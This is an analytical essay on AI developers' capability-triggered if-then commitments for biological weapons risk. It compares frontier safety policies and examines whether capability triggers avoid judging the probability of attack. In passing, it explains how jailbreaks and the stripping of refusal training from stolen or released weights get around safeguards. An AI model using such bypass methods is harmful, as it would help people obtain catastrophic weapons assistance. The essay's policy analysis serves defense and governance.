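# If-then commitments on AI and biological weapons: safeguards triggered by capability instead of by the probability of attack

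## What is a capability-triggered if-then commitment?

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule a regulator imposes on one, that if a model has capability X, the developer will hold it back until safeguards Y are in place. In the most discussed example, a company promises that once one of its models could give real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, the company will block dangerous answers, restrict access and guard the model against theft. The "if" part depends only on what the model can do, not on how many people want a biological weapon or how likely any of them is to try to get one.

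Most of these commitments are voluntary. Companies publish them in documents generally called frontier safety policies, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Companies use different terms for the capability that triggers a safeguard, such as "threshold", "tripwire" or "critical capability level". Here, "capability trigger" covers all of them.

### Trigger, test, safeguards, delay

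Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a September 2024 primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank on international affairs. He worries about a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, as an expert adviser would. Only a small share of people know how to make such a weapon, and few of them would ever want to, but the model would give expert help to anyone able to use it.

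The trigger in Karnofsky's example is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He gives rough figures for the person's means and for the chance in his footnotes. The trigger is based on the idea of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. A model that repeats what any textbook contains gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming.

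Testers try to determine whether a model has reached the trigger. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle it, in which determined people without relevant training would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help while a control group tried without it. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in or, far more often, questions about biology and chemistry. Because these are easier than making and releasing a weapon, a model that does badly on them would probably be a poor adviser. Doing well doesn't establish that a model would be a good one, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. A model that looks harmless in testing might also do better with a different prompt, further training or extra tools.

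For these reasons a commitment usually has a buffer, so that the safeguards come due once a model seems close to the trigger. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at first set a numerical buffer. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) and keep a sixfold safety margin. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure, but kept the fourfold interval between rounds of testing. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the trigger. Under such a rule-out standard, a developer treats the trigger as reached unless tests show otherwise.

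Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the safeguards must address two ways around that training. A user can often get past it with a jailbreak, a pattern of dialogue that leads a model to give answers it would normally refuse. Someone can also remove it by altering the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that together make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, whether stolen or publicly released by the developer, can run the model privately and strip out its training to refuse. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may therefore deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

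A classifier can help meet the deployment condition. It is a separate AI model that reads the user's request and the main model's answer as it appears, and can intervene before the answer is complete. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 had four layers of safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). These were real-time classifiers; access controls, with vetting for partners who need looser limits; a slower, more thorough check of the model's output; and a process for patching newly discovered jailbreaks.

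The last part is delay, without which the commitment would be little more than a plan to work on safeguards. A developer that cannot meet the two conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky takes this to mean, in practice, pausing further development once there are warning signs.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul summit

The founding text is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its present protections, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous. A good policy would specify which observations would signal danger, which protections would then be needed, and how the developer would catch those signs early. It would also include a readiness to pause and a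 way for outsiders to check that the developer was keeping its promises.

METR's first example was bioweapons. If a developer could not stop users from getting a model's help with these weapons, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not protect the model's weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and build no more models able to give such help until its security was strong enough to protect them.

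Anthropic had adopted the first policy of this kind a week earlier, on September 19, 2023. It sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A level 2 system might give instructions for building a bioweapon, but they would be too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine offers. Level 3 began where a system substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect was its commitment to pause or delay whenever safety procedures fell behind. The company no longer makes that commitment unconditionally.

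OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In May 2024, at an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to write similar frameworks. The Seoul text is about risk more than capability. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable." In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

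Most companies then chose capabilities as their triggers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls if-then commitments a key part of these frameworks and compares the versions of twelve companies. It also notes that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Such a threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance by setting a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a given number of people. Several developers had by then strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had reached a capability trigger, and they did not need a quantitative risk threshold to do so.

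*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the structure of these policies *nested*, which fits because a typical policy stacks several triggers, each with its own safeguards.

### The wording of the biological triggers

When a commitment takes effect depends on how its trigger is defined, and developers define theirs differently. Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) divides weapons into "non-novel" and "novel". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and since April 2026 has also had a lower "tracked" level.

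| Trigger | Who gets the help | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without one of the few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
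| OpenAI, High | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one, if the model can do the work through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or (the model alone) carry a regulated or new one through the full engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated |
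| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Mount attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |

The safeguards differ too. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its present ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at its High level to outsiders. At its Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate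 safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Before it releases a model at the critical level to outsiders, it also requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's non-novel row, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's critical level all address much the same fear, that people with modest skills or means will be able to do what only experts could do before, but their triggers differ. Taken literally, OpenAI's fires once a novice can *create* a threat, while Anthropic's also requires that the novice be able to deploy it. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which is harm weighted by its probability, so somebody at the company has to judge how often the actors in its scenarios would succeed. All three describe in words how much help is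 enough. Anthropic writes "significantly" and OpenAI "meaningful," and neither gives a number.

The choice of baseline, shown in the right-hand column of the table, matters more than it may seem to. If a developer compared each model only with last year's, every release could look like a small step while the total help on offer kept growing, a problem Bengio and colleagues warn about. A baseline fixed in the past, such as the tools of 2021, avoids this by counting all the help that AI has added since then. But it cannot show a model's marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the dangers already present, including those from rival models. If a competitor's product already gives novices the same help, a second model with that ability still sets off OpenAI's trigger, although keeping it off the market might protect nobody. Google DeepMind considers rival models later, when it decides whether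 the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It may then count in the release's favor that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it has its own definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework for complying with the law gives that definition as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, in its Preparedness Framework, is much higher: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy does not use the statutory meaning. It uses "catastrophic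 risk" in what it calls the plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A "foreseeable and material" risk must have some likelihood, but the definition as OpenAI gives it doesn't specify how much. To apply the definition to biological weapons, OpenAI uses three capability tiers, and the upper two repeat the High and Critical wording of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

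### Possibility and probability

People argue for precautions from possibility or from probability. An argument from possibility concludes that someone should guard against a harm because it could happen. OpenAI's test for which dangers to track starts with this kind of reasoning, counting a danger as "plausible" if it is possible to identify a causal pathway from AI to severe harm. An argument from probability also considers how often people will attempt that pathway and how often they will succeed. The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred. If one person makes an attempt in the next decade, the model adds 0.009 expected successful attacks. If a hundred people do, it adds 0.9. A test of the model would show the same tenfold uplift either way,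 but the case for expensive safeguards is a hundred times stronger if a hundred people make an attempt.

A capability trigger responds to the tenfold uplift, regardless of the number of attempts. Whether such a rule is a sound guide to how much protection a model needs depends on whether it works without judgments of likelihood or only leaves them unstated, and on whether anyone can tell when a model has reached the trigger. It also depends on whether the if-then form avoids the errors of earlier thinking about bioterrorism, which also started from what terrorists could do.

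## Why tie safeguards to a capability, and does that avoid judging probabilities?

In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky defends if-then commitments mainly on practical grounds. People disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous, strong safeguards take a long time to build, and testers need to know what to test for. None of these reasons depends on how often people will attempt biological attacks. But someone first has to choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and that choice is hard to defend without some view of how likely attacks are.

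### The case for a conditional promise

Suppose one manager at an AI company expects that within a year a model will be able to coach a novice through making a weapon, and a colleague thinks no model ever will. They disagree about how urgent safeguards are, but they can agree that the safeguards must be in place if such a model arrives. The worried manager expects the company to pay for safeguards soon, while the colleague expects it to pay for little beyond some testing. Karnofsky thinks this compromise could appeal to both camps. He hopes for something similar in the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. People could discuss which capabilities would make a release unsafe instead of arguing over whether open models are good or bad.

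The compromise settles only disagreements about timing. Let q be the probability that a model reaches the trigger, B the benefit of the safeguards if one does, and C their cost. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the promise is worth q × (B − C). Two people who disagree only about q will still agree on whether the promise is worth making, because q doesn't change the sign. But someone who thinks almost nobody would attempt an attack, even with expert help, will put B very low. If B is below C, that person should reject the promise however soon the capability arrives. Karnofsky's primer provisionally assumes that some version of the commitment has benefits greater than its costs, and doesn't try to resolve disagreements about B.

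The compromise also lasts only until a model reaches the trigger or its developer can't show that it hasn't. After that, timing is no longer in dispute, and people can argue only over B and C. Several developers are already at that point with at least one biological trigger.

The second reason is that safeguards take time to build. A company can't make a model resistant to jailbreaks or secure its weights against determined thieves in a week. With a commitment, a company that expects the capability in a certain number of years can work backwards to decide whom to hire and what to build. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic, which reported that several teams, including security, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 standard in time. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build good safeguards because they can't release powerful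 models without them.

Lead time also limits where if-then commitments are useful. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a follow-up published that December, that if a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can skip the conditional promise and adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. The conditional form is for safeguards that are costly or need years of preparation. Preparing for them requires a forecast of when the capability will arrive, so the two managers will still disagree about this year's budget even after signing the same promise. But they can check that forecast against each new model, whereas a forecast of what terrorists will attempt is much harder to check.

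The third reason is that a written trigger gives testers a target, though in practice the target was vague. In the December paper, Karnofsky points to phrases in company policies, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", that testers could interpret in many ways. This did little harm while models failed easy tests, because they were far from the trigger on almost any reading. Once models pass those tests, the results are neither reassuring nor a clear warning. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, it might test whether a model can guide an amateur through all of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model could pass and still add little danger in the real world, but Karnofsky argues that because no harder test would be practical, the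 developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has reached the trigger.

Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments won't satisfy everyone. People who think the danger is huge and imminent may find them too lax, because no test can completely rule out a capability. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance. The commitments also suit a biological attack, a single catastrophe that safeguards might prevent, better than harms that build up over many small incidents. Those may be better handled by watching for them and reacting.

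### The factors in an expected loss

To see which judgments a capability trigger leaves out, it helps to split the expected yearly loss from biological attacks into four factors:

expected yearly loss = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

A capable actor here is a person or group with the skills and means for a serious attempt, including any help from AI. Published risk models usually combine the first two factors. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for instance, uses an attempt rate, a success rate and a severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the expected harm, measured in casualties.

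*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also breaks the chance of a successful attack into stages. The attacker must complete every stage, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has four stages with chances of 50, 20, 20 and 50 percent, which gives an overall chance of 1 percent. If a model raises one of the 20 percent chances to 80 percent, the overall chance rises fourfold, to 4 percent. But if the other 20 percent stage is physical work that the model can't help with, the overall chance can't exceed 20 percent, however good the model's advice on the other stages. According to the paper, this kind of limit may weaken because laboratory automation could turn some physical obstacles into problems of information.

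An attacker can complete some stages by more than one route. They might get the same knowledge from a textbook, a colleague or a model, and they fail at that stage only if every route fails. A model therefore adds little where another route was already easy, which is why the definition of uplift compares the model with other resources.

The paper calls an attack's chance of success the critical parameter for designing thresholds. AI affects it most directly, and testers can in principle measure it stage by stage. The paper gives no values for the number of biological attacks or the harm from each.

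Company triggers have much the same focus. Karnofsky's example sets a minimum chance of success but treats damage as a category. The weapon must be "catastrophically damaging", and beyond that the trigger doesn't distinguish between a bad outcome and one a hundred times worse. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which takes up Karnofsky's example, objects that AI risk also includes the size and structure of the harm that follows once someone gets past a critical barrier.

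The trigger indirectly tracks the number of capable actors. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble influenza viruses, adding that others might put the number lower. A model that could stand in for such an expert would raise the number of capable people enormously. But if that number grows tenfold, attempts will grow tenfold only if the newcomers are as inclined to attack as the people who already had the skills, and testing a model can't show whether they are.

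Such a test also can't show whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* leaves open whether help with planning mainly raises the success rate or the attempt rate. It quotes the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which notes that non-state groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so complex. A model that removed some of that complexity could therefore raise the success rate a good deal. It could also lead people who would have given up to go ahead. A laboratory trial can't detect that second effect, because researchers tell the participants to attempt the task.

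### Two observers and one commitment

Suppose two observers, a pessimist and a skeptic, disagree only about how often people will attempt an attack. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Pessimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors, with the model's help | 1 million | 1 million |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 (one a decade) | 0.001 (one in a thousand years) |
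| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Damage from a success | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $1 billion | $10 million |

The two observers' estimates of attempts differ a hundredfold, so their estimates of expected loss do too. A capability trigger doesn't depend on these estimates. Both observers agree about what the model can do, so the commitment requires the same safeguards from the developer whichever of them is right.

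Whether that is a defect depends partly on what the safeguards cost. Assume that almost every attempt would fail without the model, and that the safeguards work perfectly, so they prevent the whole expected loss. Both observers should want the safeguards if they cost $5 million a year, and neither should if they cost $2 billion. At $100 million, the pessimist should still want them, but by the skeptic's estimate they cost ten times what the protection is worth. The observers therefore don't need to agree about attempts when safeguards are very cheap or very expensive, but for costs in between, the commitment favors one side of the argument.

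The skeptic may still have a reason to accept the safeguards. If the skeptic admits a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist is right, the expected loss is a tenth of $1 billion plus nine-tenths of $10 million, or $109 million a year, which makes the $100 million safeguards just worth buying. When nobody knows the attempt rate to within a factor of a hundred, the high estimates dominate the average. This is a respectable argument for a rule that ignores the attempt rate, but it still depends on a probability, and it fails if the skeptic gives the pessimist only one chance in a hundred of being right.

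Experience won't quickly settle the dispute between the skeptic and the pessimist. *Dark Speculation* uses a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random at some average rate and each does a random amount of damage. The expected loss is the average rate multiplied by the average damage. If attempts arrive this way, a decade without one is almost certain on the skeptic's view and has a 37 percent chance on the pessimist's. Even if the pessimist is right, a decade without a *successful* attack has a chance of about 90 percent. A developer could wait decades for the attack record to resolve the dispute, while tests of a model take weeks or months. This is probably the best practical argument for basing the trigger on capability, although the attempt rate remains just as important.

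### The probabilities inside the trigger

The trigger also includes a probability. In the notes to his primer, Karnofsky suggests that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10 percent. He has in mind a person who probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep relevant expertise. He doesn't specify the amount of damage, but as a point of reference he cites a paper on pandemic preparedness that puts the toll of COVID-19 at 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

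The 10 percent figure is the chance that an attempt would succeed, so a developer can try to estimate it without knowing whether anyone will make one. The safeguards also involve likelihoods about what would happen if someone tried. A determined user must "reliably" fail to get the dangerous advice, and it must be "highly unlikely" that a terrorist could obtain the weights.

Karnofsky's December paper sets out how to choose which capabilities should have triggers. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion, if developers take no strong precautions. This is a different kind of likelihood, because whether a catastrophe happens depends on whether people attempt to cause one.

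The main text gives no figure for either phrase. If "substantial" again means 10 percent, a $10 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion. A $100 billion catastrophe has the same expected cost at a likelihood of 1 percent, so 1 percent is one reasonable reading of "nontrivial". Over ten years, the pessimist would put the chance of at least one successful $100 billion attack at a little under 10 percent, well above that threshold, and the skeptic would put it at about 0.1 percent, well below it. On this reading, the pessimist would set a trigger for this capability and the skeptic wouldn't, even though they agree completely about the model.

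Karnofsky also gives a stricter standard, which he says applies in principle. The reduction in expected damage from the safeguards should outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses or restrictions on them. Expected damage depends on all four factors, so applying this standard requires at least a rough idea of the attempt rate. He calls it a high bar, and accepts that "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" will inevitably play a large part in which commitments people make.

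Karnofsky and several collaborators made rough estimates of the damage each threat could do, with and without strong safeguards, but at the time nobody had published an in-depth report of this kind of threat modeling for any of the triggers on his list. For basic chemical and biological weapons, he argues briefly in the paper that damage of trillions of dollars or more is plausible because COVID-19 cost trillions. He doesn't estimate how often anyone would try to use such weapons. For cyberattacks, he does consider frequency. He notes that significant attacks have cost tens of billions of dollars in some years and that many years have had none, and he concludes that the case for a trigger is probably weaker than for some of the other threats. The biological argument might hold up if it also accounted for frequency, but the paper doesn't attempt this. Karnofsky presents the list as a sketch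 that further analysis might shorten or lengthen. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies had explained even less. According to Karnofsky, the policies they had published by then included no explanation of how they had chosen their triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, gives one developer's framework 0 percent on whether it expresses its tolerance for every risk as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. That framework's trigger for cyberattacks applies when an attacker with a talented undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Its biological trigger applies when a non-expert "can" make a pandemic agent with the model's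 help. Even "can" requires a judgment about probability, because a tester has to decide whether one success in a thousand attempts is enough.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability thresholds don't necessarily replace estimates of risk and can contain an unstated tolerance for it. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk but recognize why developers use it. Estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and tend to span a very broad range, while a company needs a clear line. If a developer tried to base its trigger on expected deaths per year, plausible estimates might fall on both sides of any limit it chose.

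### The anatomy of a precautionary rule

Philosophers studied rules like this long before anyone applied them to AI. The precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, is a family of rules for acting against a possible harm before science has established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the idea as "better safe than sorry" and describes many competing versions.

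In 1999 Per Sandin found that most versions of the precautionary principle that prescribe action can be recast as an if-then sentence with four elements. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) explain in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that the "if" part describes a threat and states that it is uncertain, while the "then" part describes a response and makes it mandatory. A usable rule of this kind has to specify the kind of hazard, the level of evidence required, the measures to take and how binding they are. In 2002 Neil Manson arrived at a similar structure with three parts, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) set out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*: a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much must be known about the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy.

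A biological if-then commitment fits this structure well, except that its knowledge condition has to cover both the model and the people who might misuse it.

| Part of the rule | In a biological commitment | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | An attack with a chemical or biological weapon that causes catastrophic damage | How much damage is catastrophic |
| Knowledge condition, for the model | Evidence that the model can give the required help, or a lack of evidence that it can't | How much help is enough, and how strong the evidence must be |
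| Knowledge condition, for the attackers | No evidence about attempts required | What attempt rate, if any, the authors of the trigger had in mind |
| Remedy | Safeguards on use and on the weights, with delay if they aren't ready | How reliably the safeguards must work |
| Force (Sandin's fourth element) | The safeguards "must" be in place | When the developer may change the promise |

The damage condition varies more than the policies' similar wording suggests. One possible definition of catastrophic risk that METR offers is a risk that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Karnofsky uses thresholds of $10 billion and $100 billion, and OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is in the hundreds of billions. The lowest and highest dollar thresholds differ roughly a hundredfold, as do the pessimist's and the skeptic's estimates of attempts.

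If-then commitments specify the remedy more clearly than much of the environmental tradition does. Turner and Hartzell examine a well-known statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, under which "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity threatens health or the environment. They complain that it doesn't specify who must take the measures or bear the burden, or what kind of measure would be enough. An if-then commitment makes the developer responsible for acting. It also separates what Turner and Hartzell call abstinence, which means not doing the risky thing (such as holding a model back), from prevention, which makes harm less likely if the activity goes ahead (such as blocking dangerous answers). The developer doesn't bear the whole burden, though, since the model may also refuse to answer biologists' legitimate questions.

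The knowledge condition is the hardest part to set, a difficulty Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity needs precautions, but if the rule requires strong evidence, it no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. A capability trigger handles this by requiring substantial evidence about the model and none about the attackers. This makes sense if evidence about models is much easier to get. But it sets the knowledge condition for attackers as low as possible, since it is enough that someone *might* try.

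Manson objected to rules that rest on possibility alone. He imagined a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for unbelief might be eternal. The standard reply to Pascal is that God might punish people who believe only to avoid a penalty. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Withholding a capable model, for example, could conceivably delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. A rule based on mere possibility therefore supports both taking the precaution and rejecting it, so it gives no guidance.

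A biological commitment avoids this objection only if someone has judged that attacks are likely enough to matter. That judgment takes much less than a full estimate of the probability. Sandin and colleagues propose combining precaution with a *de minimis* rule, a cutoff below which a probability is too small to bother with. Their example is an imaginary food coloring with a 1 in 10^19 chance of causing cancer over a lifetime, which nobody should feel obliged to ban. To apply a cutoff, a regulator needs to know only whether the probability is above or below it. Whoever sets a biological trigger could do the same. They would need to decide only whether attempts are frequent enough to justify the safeguards, without choosing between the pessimist's rate and the skeptic's.

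The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a rule for deciding without reliable probabilities. It is a precautionary version of maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he limits it to cases that meet four conditions: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are "realistic". Biological misuse of AI arguably meets the first and third. It fits the second poorly, because developers and their users care a great deal about what a better model can do, and Karnofsky counts the loss of those benefits as a downside. The fourth requires a judgment about likelihood, since someone has to decide which threats are realistic.

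The word "plausible" causes similar trouble. Karnofsky's first requirement for a trigger is a link to a "plausible threat model", a credible account of how the harm would happen. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends a precautionary rule based on plausible threats, warns that a threat can be plausible without being probable. In his account, it can be plausible because it is coherent and supported by scientific arguments, even if everyone thinks it will almost certainly never happen. By that standard, an AI-assisted biological attack could count as plausible based on the biology alone.

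### From the release decision to the drafting of the policy

When test results come in, a developer with a capability trigger has to judge what the model can do for someone attempting an attack, and whether the safeguards would stop that person. It usually doesn't have to forecast attacks. Google DeepMind's trigger is a partial exception, because it depends on expected harm in a set of scenarios. In most cases, though, a company can prepare a release without settling the argument between the pessimist and the skeptic, which its staff could hardly do in the weeks before a launch.

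The people who wrote the trigger had to take a side in that argument, whether or not they noticed. By requiring costly safeguards for a given capability, they treated attempts as frequent enough to justify the expense, or treated the attempt rate as so uncertain that the high estimates should prevail. It is better to make this judgment during drafting, when policy writers can consult outside experts and don't yet have a finished product waiting. But the trigger then stays fixed until someone revises the policy, even if a violent movement interested in biology appears and the attempt rate rises tenfold. It would also stay fixed if better screening of DNA orders made attacks much harder to carry out, unless the developer's tests took the screening into account. Published policies rarely give reasons for their triggers, so an outsider who sees a trigger change can't tell which of the four factors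 the company thinks has changed.

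## What went wrong when bioterrorism was judged by what was possible, and does the if-then form repeat it?

In the 1990s American officials had to decide how much to spend on defenses against biological terrorism. Hardly anyone had attempted a serious attack, so officials had little evidence for estimating how often one would happen. Many officials and experts instead based their judgments on what an attacker could do to an unprepared city. Critics objected at the time that this was no guide to how much protection was worth buying. A capability trigger is also based on what someone could do, so the same objection may apply.

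### The defense of worst-case thinking, and an attack on it

The best-known defense of reasoning from possibilities is *Worst Cases*, by the disaster sociologist Lee Clarke (2005). He observes that people now equate reason with probabilistic thinking, so worrying about an unlikely event looks foolish. Worst-case or "possibilistic" thinking puts consequences ahead of probabilities. Clarke wants it to balance probabilistic thinking, not replace it. In the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of airline passengers, who know that a crash is extremely unlikely but also what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the probability and the consequences. Similarly, he notes that people call it irresponsible to go without life insurance, even though a buyer probably won't die today.

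The insurance example supports a weaker conclusion than Clarke wants. An unlikely loss can be worth guarding against if it is large enough, but the buyer still has to consider how unlikely it is. Insurers set premiums from death rates, and a sensible customer compares the premium with the chance and size of the loss. A healthy thirty-year-old who spent half of every salary on life insurance would be making a mistake, however terrible an early death would be for the family.

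Clarke's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that some disasters have never happened before, so an estimate based only on past frequency would put their likelihood at zero. He quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who said that things that have never happened before happen all the time, and he mentions Chernobyl and the attacks of September 11, 2001. But Sagan's remark is about unprecedented events as a class. Suppose there are a thousand independent catastrophes that have never happened, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one happens is 63 percent, while the chance of any particular one is still one in a thousand. People should therefore expect unprecedented events, but this doesn't help them decide which catastrophe to prepare for.

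Another sociologist, Frank Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks there is already far too much possibilistic thinking. He mainly objects that people treat what can go wrong as what is likely to go wrong. He finds this habit among environmental campaigners and supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2002 a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. President George W. Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof. If officials reason like this, a lack of evidence can never count against acting, and the imagined catastrophe is so large that they give little weight to the harm and expense of a war. Furedi cites the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, who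 concluded that the precautionary approach to Iraq had made the world more dangerous.

Furedi's account is too sweeping in places. One of his opening examples is a panel of experts who told Congress in 2008 that a biological attack on the United States was likely by 2013, which is already a claim about probability. If the panel had a poor basis for it, the fault was bad estimation, and demanding more probabilities wouldn't have helped. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) calls it the guru fallacy to rely on experts' probabilities for a question on which nobody has shown that the experts have relevant experience. Stirling (2016), who studies the politics of science and technology, complains that critics of precaution often pay little attention to the form it takes in a particular case. They favor a "science based" assessment instead, in which analysts reduce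 their uncertainty to single probabilities for possibilities they suppose they have fully described.

Declining to give a number is therefore sometimes the honest answer. But a planner who declines still needs some way to decide which possibilities are worth acting on.

### When a mere possibility is reason enough

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson wrote *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) about nanotechnology, which was then so new that nobody could put meaningful probabilities on its dangers. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for one that draws a conclusion from the bare fact that an action may have certain consequences. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B should not happen, and therefore nobody should do A.

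An argument from mere possibility can be good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously heed the warning, because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to diseased organs, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument has the same form but is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than present treatments do, and people could die if the research stopped.

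Anyone can produce mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could not acting. People then tend to consider only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, or pick the ones that suit a view they already hold.

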